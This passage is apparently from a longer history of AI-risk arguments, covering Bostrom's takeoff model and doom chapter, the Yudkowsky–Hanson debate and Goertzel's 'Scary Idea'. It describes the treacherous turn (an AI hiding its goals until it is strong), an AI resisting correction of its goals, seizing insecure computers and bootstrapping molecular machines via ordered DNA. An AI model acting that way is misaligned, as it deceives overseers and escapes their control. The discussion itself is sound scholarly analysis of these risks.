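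Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, summarized and criticized this chapter in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Bostrom's model is one equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter, weighted by how skilfully they apply it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort brings only a small gain. As Grace notes, the equation is true by definition, and we can't use it to predict anything until we specify how the two quantities change.

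Early on, human programmers supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. After crossover, a smarter system applies more effort to itself, which makes it smarter still. How quickly it improves then depends on recalcitrance.

If the system supplies all of its own effort, in proportion to its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance is constant, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *aI*, where *a* is a constant. The solution is exponential growth, *I* = *I*₀e^(*at*), in which each doubling takes the same time.

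If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, a system that is twice as smart applies twice the effort against half the resistance, so it improves four times as fast. The equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *aI*², with the solution *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *aI*₀*t*). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and intelligence grows without limit as *t* approaches 1/(*aI*₀). No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, so the model must break down before then, but growth could be extremely quick up to that point.

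The table compares the two cases for a system that starts at 1 and is initially improving at a rate of 100% a year.

| Time | Constant recalcitrance | Recalcitrance halves when intelligence doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 months | 2.1 | 4 |
| 10.5 months | 2.4 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2.7 | No finite value |

If recalcitrance instead doubles whenever intelligence does, the extra effort and the extra resistance cancel out. The system then improves by the same amount every year even though it is doing all the work itself, so self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an explosion.

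Exponential growth doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. If superintelligence means a thousandfold improvement, the system needs about ten doublings to reach it. At the rate in the table's middle column, ten doublings take about seven years, which is a moderate takeoff. If each doubling takes five years, they take half a century, which is a slow takeoff.

Bostrom therefore gives several reasons to expect strong effort and low resistance around the human level. A project might be one key insight short of success, so that finding it makes performance jump. The project could also buy far more hardware at short notice. An AI that had just learned to read well could read the whole internet and absorb what people have already written. Its new abilities would attract interest and money, and after crossover the machine's own growing effort would add to this. By contrast, he thinks that better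 diets and public health quickly reach diminishing returns as ways to raise human intelligence, and that organisations are very hard to improve.

Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, and that a slow one cannot be excluded. The fast and moderate categories together run from minutes to years, so his conclusion would be correct if superintelligence followed human-level AI by three years. He does not conclude that a takeoff of hours or days is more likely than one of years.

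Grace thought the case was weak even for this broad conclusion. She agreed that effort would increase as AI became more impressive, but pointed out that effort increases on all sorts of projects and they don't take over the world. To reach crossover, a single project has to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and she found nothing in the chapter to show that an AI project would grow that large. Bostrom gave no figures for how much the effort would grow or for where crossover lies.

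She used Google to show how far away crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, the improvement would save them 0.05% of their time and hardly speed up the next improvement. The feedback would become noticeable only if Google's products did a large part of its employees' work.

Grace also doubted that unused resources would remain when AI reached human level. If reading the internet or buying more hardware helped so much, developers would probably have done both already. One reader replied that a less capable AI might be unable to read at all, so its abilities could jump when it learned, but conceded that someone would then have to explain the jump. Grace thought that large-scale cases of a last missing insight were rare, and that the same argument would apply to any technology.

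She also briefly checked the effect of money. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, but she saw surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of technical progress. This was only one example, and she hadn't looked into it further.

Grace said that the chapter did not establish Bostrom's conclusion, but that she had not shown it to be false. Her criticism also bears on the risk of catastrophe, because a project that never outgrows the rest of the world can't easily impose its goals on everyone.

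### "Is the default outcome doom?"

In the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers the question in the chapter's title with a series of hedged claims. He first argues that the first superintelligence "might" get far enough ahead of its rivals to gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. This claim relies on a takeoff fast enough to leave competitors behind. If the superintelligence did gain that advantage, the future would depend on its goals.

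Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. We therefore can't assume that it would value kindness or knowledge as a wise human might. Bostrom adds that it is technically much easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one with human values. Without a special effort, he writes, the first superintelligence may have some such simple or random goal.

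He then applies the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and removing threats. A machine whose goal is to calculate more digits of pi can always use more computers. Humans might threaten its plans, and our bodies and surroundings are made of atoms it could use. Bostrom limits this claim to "many situations".

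Bostrom concludes from these claims that the outcome could easily be humanity's rapid extinction. He presents this as the outline of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome", and says it still has loose ends. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a seminar handout that reconstructs the reasoning, uses the same phrase in its main thesis and adds that an explosion of machine intelligence is itself a "serious possibility".

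In that phrase, "default" limits the claim to a world in which nobody makes the special effort, and Bostrom spends much of the rest of the book on what such an effort would involve. "Plausible" means that we should take the outcome seriously, but it is much weaker than "probable". Goertzel's "very likely" is stronger than Bostrom's own wording here.

The hedges are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a reader gives each of the three claims the same probability, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is about 13% if that probability is 50%, 34% if it is 70%, and 73% if it is 90%. A reader with any of these estimates could describe catastrophe as a plausible default outcome.

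The rest of the chapter addresses the obvious objection that people would test an AI before trusting it. A passage published separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes how such testing could fail. In this scenario, AI becomes safer for years as it becomes smarter, with self-driving cars having fewer accidents and military robots hitting fewer bystanders. People who warned of disaster have repeatedly been wrong. Researchers test a new, more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves well, and then release it.

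Bostrom calls what happens next the treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. This can happen even if the AI didn't plan it from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by being helpful and pleasant. Later it becomes smart enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, and it may hide the idea until nobody can stop it.

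Bostrom tells the story to show how something "could be the case", although its last sentence, "And so we boldly go toward our doom", looks like a prediction when quoted alone. He argues that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. If he is right, we should be less confident of noticing a dangerous AI in time, but he does not say how often an AI that passes its tests would turn on its makers.

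Bostrom also describes ways an AI could go disastrously wrong while doing what its makers literally asked. The sponsor with electrodes is an example of "perverse instantiation", in which the AI satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. In "infrastructure profusion", it turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for some modest goal, like the giant calculator of 2002. In "mind crime", it mistreats conscious beings that exist only inside its own computations. The philosopher John Danaher, discussing the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that even a minor error in specifying the goals could lead to disaster, because the AI would have such an advantage over everyone else. Bostrom thinks there could also be many harmless failures, such as a project that runs out of money before it builds anything dangerous.

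Bostrom therefore does not commit to a particular probability of AI catastrophe in the chapter, either overall or on the condition that nobody has found a way to control the machine. In the book's opening chapter, he writes that an intelligence explosion would deserve serious study even if we knew the chance of one to be only moderately small. He adds that we don't know this, but gives no estimate of his own.

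### What Bostrom told interviewers

Bostrom's interviews come closest to giving a probability of AI catastrophe, although The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him as someone who "rarely makes concrete predictions". In October 2011, while still working on *Superintelligence*, he told a group of Oxford transhumanists that even with "pretty much a random goal" an AI would develop tendencies harmful to humans. He knew of no control method, or combination of methods, that anyone could yet be fully confident in.

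He took a similar position after the book came out. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, from September 2014, he says that most possible final goals seem to have implications like those of his paperclip example, in which a machine uses the atoms in our bodies to make more paperclips. This doesn't give us the probability of catastrophe, because programmers won't choose a goal at random. The chance that they pick a deadly one could be much lower than the share of possible goals that are deadly, though it could still be high if safe goals are very hard to specify. When asked how long we have before a machine becomes superintelligent, he said that nobody knows.

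That year, the journalist Kathleen Miles reported in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* that, according to Bostrom, the catastrophic scenario was the more likely one "as it stands". If she understood him correctly, this is his most pessimistic statement about AI alone before 2015, since it implies a probability above 50%. But it is her paraphrase, and the answers she quotes contain no percentage and don't support the deadline in her headline.

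In those answers, Bostrom said that controlling a superintelligence was "not impossible" but "extremely difficult", and that he worried someone would build one before anybody had solved the problem. He counted perhaps six people working on it full time. He also said that a sane and well-organised humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build one safely, and then perhaps wait another generation or two to check for mistakes. His advice had changed a great deal since 2002, when he wanted superintelligence early, but we can't tell whether his estimate of the danger had also changed.

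Comments in a later online discussion attribute lower figures to him. In one, the commenter recalls him saying in a lecture on *Superintelligence* that the risk of doom was less than 50%. According to another, he seems to have believed in 2014 that it was less than 20%. Both figures are second-hand and give only an upper limit, with no date by which doom would happen.

The lecture and the interview need not conflict, because "as it stands" may mean "if the control problem remains unsolved". Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe has an 80% chance if the problem remains unsolved and a 5% chance if somebody solves it, and that there is a 60% chance of a solution in time. The overall probability is then 35% (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5%). Someone who believed this could tell a journalist that catastrophe was the likelier outcome as things stood, and tell an audience that the risk was below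 50%, without changing their mind. To put the overall risk below 20% as well, they would have to think a solution in time more than 80% likely, which is harder to reconcile with the worry that Bostrom expressed to Miles.

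## Yudkowsky's fast takeoff and the debate with Robin Hanson

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, meaning one that lasted anywhere from minutes to years. Yudkowsky had argued since at least 2006 for a more specific claim, that a single AI in one place would probably improve itself too quickly for anyone else to keep up. Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, argued against him at length. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he thought the gains would spread through the whole economy.

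Yudkowsky made his case mainly in a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a blog debate with Hanson in late 2008, and a technical report in 2013. The volume came out in 2008, but Yudkowsky (2006) had finished a draft of the chapter by 31 August 2006, more than two years before the main blog posts. He thanked Bostrom, Ćirković and Hanson for their comments on the chapter.

### How self-improvement could run away

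The argument begins with two slower processes. Natural selection built the human brain without getting much better at building things. A few innovations, such as sexual reproduction, sped it up but gave it no foresight. People then accumulated knowledge, and each discovery made others easier, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. In both cases, whatever does the improving stays roughly fixed while its products get better.

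An AI that became good enough at programming might be able to rewrite the code it thinks with, and the improved version could do the next rewrite better. In the chapter, Yudkowsky concluded that an AI might make a "huge jump in intelligence" once it passed some critical threshold.

Yudkowsky took the idea of a threshold from nuclear physics. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction by slowly pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. Whether such a reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

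Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to improvements in an AI. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, one initial improvement produces about 1,667 in all (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994)) before the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006 instead, the ten-thousandth round alone contains about 400, and later rounds contain more. Programmers could therefore make steady progress for years and then see an abrupt change, as Fermi's team did after adding uranium one layer at a time.

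The abruptness of the change also depends on how soon each gain produces the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with Fermi's pile. Its *k* was 1.0006 only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. The reaction had to wait for them, so it doubled about every two minutes. The team let it run for 28 minutes, or about fourteen doublings, and then shut it down. If the immediate neutrons had been enough to give the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds, too little time for anybody to put the control rod back.

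For an AI, a slow gain might be a faster chip that needs a new factory, and a quick one might be a better algorithm or more computing time on existing machines. Yudkowsky thought an AI could make enough quick gains to transform itself before it needed any slow ones. He warned that he was using the nuclear pile to explain a process, not as evidence that minds behave like uranium. The AI case is worse in one way because an AI, unlike uranium, might work around whatever limits its growth.

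The report describes three possible worlds, depending on how much further improvement each gain in intelligence buys:

- **Fizzle:** the returns run out quickly. If an amount of work *w* buys only log(*w*) of improvement, reinvesting the improvement hardly helps. With *w* = 1,000 and logarithms to base 10, the first return is 3, and adding that back to the work raises the return only to 3.0013. AI remains too expensive to replace most skilled workers, and life goes on much as before.
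- **Combustion:** each gain leads to slightly more than one further gain, as in the world economy today. AI gradually does more of the world's thinking, and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of it.
- **Explosion:** each gain leads to much more than one further gain, and does so quickly. The first AI to cross the threshold leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky attributed roughly the second view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed that the description was fair. Yudkowsky himself defended the third view.

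Yudkowsky's main evidence for a fast takeoff was human evolution. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argued that if each step in intelligence were far harder than the one before, the later step should have taken much longer. In the chapter he also noted that humans have only about three times as much brain as chimpanzees, and six times as much prefrontal cortex, but vastly more power over the world.

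This evidence counts against a fizzle, but it supports an explosion much less strongly. Yudkowsky called his own summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified". In *New report*, the post announcing the 2013 report, he also cautioned against using the growth of hominid brains to measure how much intelligence a bigger brain adds. He thought the growth showed that extra brain had become more worthwhile, presumably because its wiring had improved. Even on the most favourable reading, the fossils show only what natural selection gained by changing brains, and a programmer, human or artificial, might gain more or less by changing an AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI, and he presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

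### Why one AI and not many

Yudkowsky expected one AI project to get far ahead of the others because he thought the leader could finish its takeoff before the others began theirs. Rapid self-improvement alone would not put one AI in charge, since a hundred projects that began it at the same time might keep one another in check.

To see how much this depends on timing, suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next one. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes long before its rival starts. If it lasts five years, the rival starts when the leader is only a tenth of the way through, and has most of the takeoff to copy the leader, buy its products or ask a government to intervene.

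Yudkowsky compared the leading AI to the human species. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but we crossed some important thresholds slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology. He called this a first-mover effect, meaning that the future depends mainly on whichever mind crosses the threshold first.

He gave several reasons why the first mover could pull away so fast, one of which was unused hardware. In a comment reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he pointed out that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Two AIs cannot both control the same computer in the way that several companies can share a good design.

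Another was the speed of thought. Neurons are slow compared with transistors, and Yudkowsky calculated that a brain a million times faster than ours is physically possible and would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. Such a mind would find human hands unbearably slow, so it would look for a faster way to act on the world.

In Yudkowsky's example, the AI works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines, which build better machines. The AI needs no new factory at the start because it uses existing knowledge and services that people haven't combined in this way.

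In the chapter, Yudkowsky guessed that once an AI could solve the protein problem, it might take about a week to get molecular machines, which would be more than 19,000 years of thinking time for the AI. The week doesn't include the time the AI took to become that capable, so it isn't his estimate for the whole takeoff.

### How fast and how likely

The table compares what Yudkowsky wrote in each source. He posted "Recursive Self-Improvement", "Hard Takeoff" and "What I Think, If Not Why" in December 2008, during the debate.

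| Text | How likely | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford chapter, 2006 draft | An AI "might" improve extremely fast; sharp jumps are "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability" | No length for the takeoff as a whole; about a week from protein design to molecular machines |
| "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff" | A fast, local takeoff is likely, and a gradual one unlikely | Weeks or hours, not years or decades |
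| "What I Think, If Not Why" | If takeoff happens, it is likely to be fast by human standards | A week is possible, but two years would be fast enough for the argument |
| *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, 2013 | One of three positions, which he defends without giving a probability | "Relatively quickly" |

Yudkowsky was more guarded about speed in the Oxford chapter than in the blog posts. He gave no length for the whole takeoff and said he was unwilling to offer narrow confidence intervals. But he was no more guarded about likelihood. "Dominant probability" is at least as strong as the "likely" of the blog posts, and he wrote it for an academic volume after comments from both editors. The passage shows no sign that Oxford's editors encouraged people to tone down their claims about AI. The 2013 report is the most cautious of the texts, and the Singularity Institute published it itself,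 under its new name.

The chapter's claim about large jumps in AI capability is partly a planning assumption. Yudkowsky argued that a plan made for a sudden takeoff could still work if AI improved slowly, but a plan that relied on slow improvement could fail disastrously if the takeoff was sudden. He therefore thought it safer to prepare for a large jump, and even someone who thought a sudden takeoff only 10% likely could accept that advice. But Yudkowsky also said that large jumps struck him as probable in the real world.

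Yudkowsky was less committed to a very short takeoff than his reputation suggests. In "What I Think, If Not Why", he described the range from a week to a century as narrow on a computer's timescale. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10¹⁵ in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He saw no special reason for a takeoff to last years rather than days just because years suit people. He then said that a two-year takeoff would still support his main argument.

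Yudkowsky predicted a hard takeoff and Bostrom predicted a fast or moderate one, but their predictions differed less than these terms suggest. On the LessWrong Wiki, which includes the article *Intelligence explosion*, "hard takeoff" could mean one lasting minutes, days or months. In Bostrom's terms, a takeoff lasting two years is moderate, and one lasting weeks falls between fast and moderate.

*Book review* (2008), a review of the Oxford volume on the blog Bayesian Investor, called some of the claims about speed in Yudkowsky's chapter implausible. The reviewer still thought it was probably the most important chapter in the book, because few people trying to build an AI seemed to understand the possibilities it described. The reviewer also thought the doubtful claims did little damage to the argument, which needed only an important first-mover advantage, and that such an advantage depends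 only weakly on speed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later made a similar point in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call extremely fast self-improvement "decently likely" but say their case doesn't require it.

One reader of *Hard takeoff* objected that without quantitative predictions, nobody could say that takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Another suggested that if an AI can't take off until it is clever enough to rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades to see it coming. In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that the threshold for takeoff should not be very far above the human level and might be below it.

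### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson opened the debate in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as investors and consider what would convince them that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

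Hanson accepted that tools can improve one another. Machine tools are used to make better machine tools, and computers help engineers design computers. But he thought these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such an important technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving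 the tools themselves.

Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A single team can have the right big idea and still lack nearly all the small ones. If AI is like this, a project that keeps its work secret gives up most of the improvements it needs.

Hanson made a related point in "I Heart Cyc", a post about Douglas Lenat's long project to write down common-sense facts for a computer. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and Hanson found this plausible. If Lenat was right, a clever new design would help less than Yudkowsky expected, because the AI would still need a vast amount of knowledge, which many projects could collect and trade.

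Hanson also listed factors that make one competitor's success more or less extreme. A winner gains more when a few crucial choices determine quality, or when each win makes the next one easier. Competitors stay closer together when they depend on one another for supplies, use common standards, or can find out what the others are doing. He thought that early life was a case of extreme success, since one form seems to have wiped out all trace of others. Farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, which he considered a good sign for the future.

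A calculation with invented numbers shows how much leaks matter. Suppose an AI project starts with a millionth of the rest of the world's capability, so it needs about twenty more doublings than the rest of the world to catch up. If the project doubles every week and the rest of the world every four weeks, it catches up in about six months. If its discoveries leak so quickly that the rest of the world doubles every eight days, it needs about three years, even though it still doubles every week.

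Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's takeoff scenario but still expected rapid growth. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky cites him as predicting that machine intelligence would make the world economy double every month to every year. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, which is well within Bostrom's range for a moderate takeoff. Hanson expected enormous numbers of people and firms to take part in this growth, so no single project would dominate the world.

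Hanson put his doubts about the local version most directly in "What Core Argument?", another post from December 2008. He took Yudkowsky to be suggesting that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that this meant about sixty doublings of its capability, or one every 2.8 hours. He argued that hardly any AI researcher or growth economist would predict such fast growth, and that the usual historical comparisons don't support it. Even over the two years that Yudkowsky was willing to allow, the AI would have to double its capability every twelve days.

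Hanson also thought the mathematics of self-improvement proved too little. If we pick two things that speed each other up and ignore everything else, the solutions to the equations can easily grow to infinity. In real economies, dozens of things speed one another up while others hold them back, and the result is usually steady exponential growth.

### Where they disagreed

Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart example by arguing that the process hadn't been recursive enough. A mouse and a word processor help a programmer, but most of the work still happens in the programmer's brain, which Engelbart couldn't upgrade. If better tools speed up only a tenth of the work of making the next tools, then even if that tenth took no time, the whole job would go only about 11% faster. An AI that could do all the work of improving itself would not have this limit.

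Hanson wasn't convinced that AI differed so much from a team of people with tools. Yudkowsky suggested adding "recursivity" to the list of factors, meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He said that he focused mostly on this factor, and that it explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it. He didn't see that an AI's early successes would help it achieve later ones any more than a human team's would.

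They also compared AI with different events. Hanson gave a lot of weight to farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard and preferred the origins of life and of human intelligence, where one winner did take nearly everything. Hanson's cases are closer to AI in that people competed, traded and copied one another, while Yudkowsky's are closer in that a new kind of mind or reproducing thing appeared for the first time. Each had only a handful of cases, and there are hardly any others that could show which similarity matters more.

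Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson didn't think this proved much, since people who argue against the expected view often gain votes in debates.

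In a post after the event, Hanson said the main issue was how powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If a single insight could make an AI better at finding the next one than all other researchers combined, that AI might well outpace the rest of the world. Hanson saw little reason to expect insights that powerful. This disagreement is narrower than the one about growth in general, and future AI research could in principle settle it.

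Bostrom, FHI's director, was closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson on takeoff. In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace later raised doubts about Bostrom's chapter that were much like Hanson's doubts about Yudkowsky. Hanson, FHI's best-known critic of a local takeoff, also criticized Bostrom's book in a 2014 blog post, "I Still Don't Get Foom". He still wanted to know why one AI project should outgrow the whole world when other innovative projects do not.

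People have sometimes attributed to Hanson a probability of less than 1% for the scenario that worried Yudkowsky, but a participant in a 2010 online discussion reported that Hanson doubted having said it. It's also unclear which event the number was supposed to describe. Someone could think it very unlikely that one AI would take over within a week, but rather more likely that AI would cause a catastrophe in some other way. Hanson's posts suggest that he thought a sudden local takeover improbable, but the 1% figure is too doubtful to use as his estimate.

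### Evidence since the debate

In 2021, Yudkowsky said that deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, had generalised earlier than the view he had argued to Hanson implied. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' AI research, but reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were mixed on how much this sped up their progress. Progress spread over months and across several companies looks more like what Hanson expected than like one project pulling far ahead in a week. But Yudkowsky expected the jump to come only after an AI could sustain its own improvement, so gradual progress with people still involved doesn't refute him.

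## The claim of near-certain doom without Friendly AI

Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. The result would depend on what that AI was trying to achieve, and he thought it would almost certainly be terrible unless the AI's makers had first solved the Friendly AI problem. Because this claim is conditional, we can't infer from it alone how likely he thought catastrophe was.

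### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky made one of his strongest statements in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009). He argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the minds that shape it have reliably inherited human values in detail. Without that inheritance, he wrote, the future will "with very high probability" be dull and pointless.

Yudkowsky gave no percentage, and the catastrophe he described was the loss of nearly everything of value, which is not the same as human extinction. He accepted a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives we couldn't understand, as long as their values had grown out of ours. By this standard, humanity could disappear and leave successors worth having, or survive in a world that had lost nearly everything of value. He usually described a more drastic failure, in which a machine fills the universe with paperclips and leaves no room for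 people, but he didn't estimate how likely that was or when it might happen.

Yudkowsky wrote in his chapter for the Oxford volume, drafted in 2006, that an AI could be dangerous without loving or hating us, because it could use our atoms for something else. He opened the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it. That warning also applies to confident predictions of doom. In an earlier paper, he described the hard part of Friendly AI as designing a goal framework that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". The word "automatically" suggests that he saw extinction as the normal result of getting this wrong.

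He still held this view in 2013. In the LessWrong discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he wrote that he saw no "particularly plausible way for a planet to survive" unless somebody did the kind of work MIRI was doing.

Michael Vassar, the institute's president in 2010, went further. In Big Think's *Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us, with Michael Vassar*, an interview that may date from after 2014, he calls it "all but certain" that humans will soon be extinct if people invent smarter-than-human AI "without due caution". This claim is still conditional, as is the title of Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) calls self-explanatory. The title's only condition is that somebody builds the machine.

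Yudkowsky gave an unconditional number at least once. In 2011, the mathematician John Baez was weighing whether to work on the environment or on Friendly AI, the choice discussed in *What To Do*. Yudkowsky commented on Baez's blog that the odds of badly done AI wiping us out were "easily larger than 10%". He added that if somebody could make a good case that the chance was under 1%, the institute would drop AI until people had dealt with more realistic dangers.

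Yudkowsky's 10%, like Bostrom's 25%, is a minimum with no deadline. He said he had no logical way of knowing the timescale and was reluctant to make one up. His comment is compatible with either a low or a high chance that somebody builds an unsafe superintelligence. Someone who was 95% sure that one would kill us all would put the overall risk just above 10% if they thought there was an 11% chance of anybody building it, and at about 86% if they thought the chance was 90%.

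Some readers compared the institute's case to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because he didn't think the chances were tiny. He said he would not take on a long-term project with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world.

A comment under his post *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, apparently his own, criticizes people who multiply a long string of conditional probabilities without listing other routes to the same result. The comment is about a project's chance of making a difference, but the point also applies to estimates of doom. If a route has five steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance of completing all five is about 33%. With three independent routes like this, the chance that at least one leads to the result is about 70%.

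### Why almost any other goal would be fatal

Yudkowsky's argument, like Bostrom's in *Superintelligence*, begins with an AI that has no ill will but can use the resources we need to live. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an AI that collects all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own goals.

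Nobody would choose an AI's goals at random, so Yudkowsky also had to explain why goals close to human values wouldn't be good enough. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagined minds that had almost all of our values but lacked one. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. Another might enjoy feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a mind was possible. He claimed that several such omissions would each ruin the future, but not that every omission would.

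Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would find endless repetition pointless only if it already disliked repetition. Evolution happened to give humans a desire for novelty for its own sake, but he thought most possible goal-seeking minds would explore only as much as was efficient, then keep repeating the best thing they had found.

Mistakes like these would matter less if people could correct them later. Yudkowsky and colleagues use Gandhi to explain why an AI's goals tend to last. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that prefers to be Friendly should likewise avoid changes that would make it unfriendly. But by the same reasoning, an AI with harmful goals would resist attempts to fix them. It might also hide those goals until it was powerful, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn". A fast takeoff would leave people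 little time to discover them.

Self-improvement also leaves very little room for error. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI making a million changes to its own code, where no change can be allowed to cause a catastrophe. If each change independently had a one in a million chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. If the chance were one in a billion per change, the overall chance would be 0.1%. They therefore wanted strong guarantees about the AI's motivations before it began changing itself.

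Near-certainty requires all of these claims to be very likely. Even if human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thought, the first mistake need not be fatal if takeoff is slow enough for people to notice that an AI has no sense of boredom and fix it.

The argument also doesn't cover AI that copies the human mind, which the institute's paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside. One example is whole brain emulation, in which a computer reproduces the workings of a particular brain. Yudkowsky and colleagues list emulations of people with known motivations as a possible route to safe AI, so the institute saw at least one alternative to designing a Friendly AI from scratch.

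### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who disagreed with the institute's view, gave it its most quotable label. He had been the institute's director of research while it helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he was still an adviser in October 2010. A blog post about his work had just attracted comments from people who hoped the project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One of them, who probably had no direct connection to the institute, compared building an AGI without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

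Goertzel (2010) replied on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that working towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something close to it, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He emphasised that he was summarising what he had heard and read from various people around the institute, not quoting any of them. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but had not found a clear logical argument for the idea.

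Goertzel's version of the claim predicts the end of humanity, while Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* predicts the loss of nearly everything worthwhile. Goertzel's version also applies much more broadly, because it says that building any AGI not proven safe would probably end in disaster, even if that AGI was in fact safe. Later in the essay, Goertzel changes "highly likely" to "almost sure to kill us all". Someone who put the chance at 70% could not accept the second wording.

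Goertzel reconstructed the argument from four premises:

| Premise, as Goertzel summarized it | Goertzel's response |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but he wasn't convinced. Enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other beings. |
| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose its respect for them. | He doubted it. Human values already take many forms and have changed over time, so he thought them fairly robust. |
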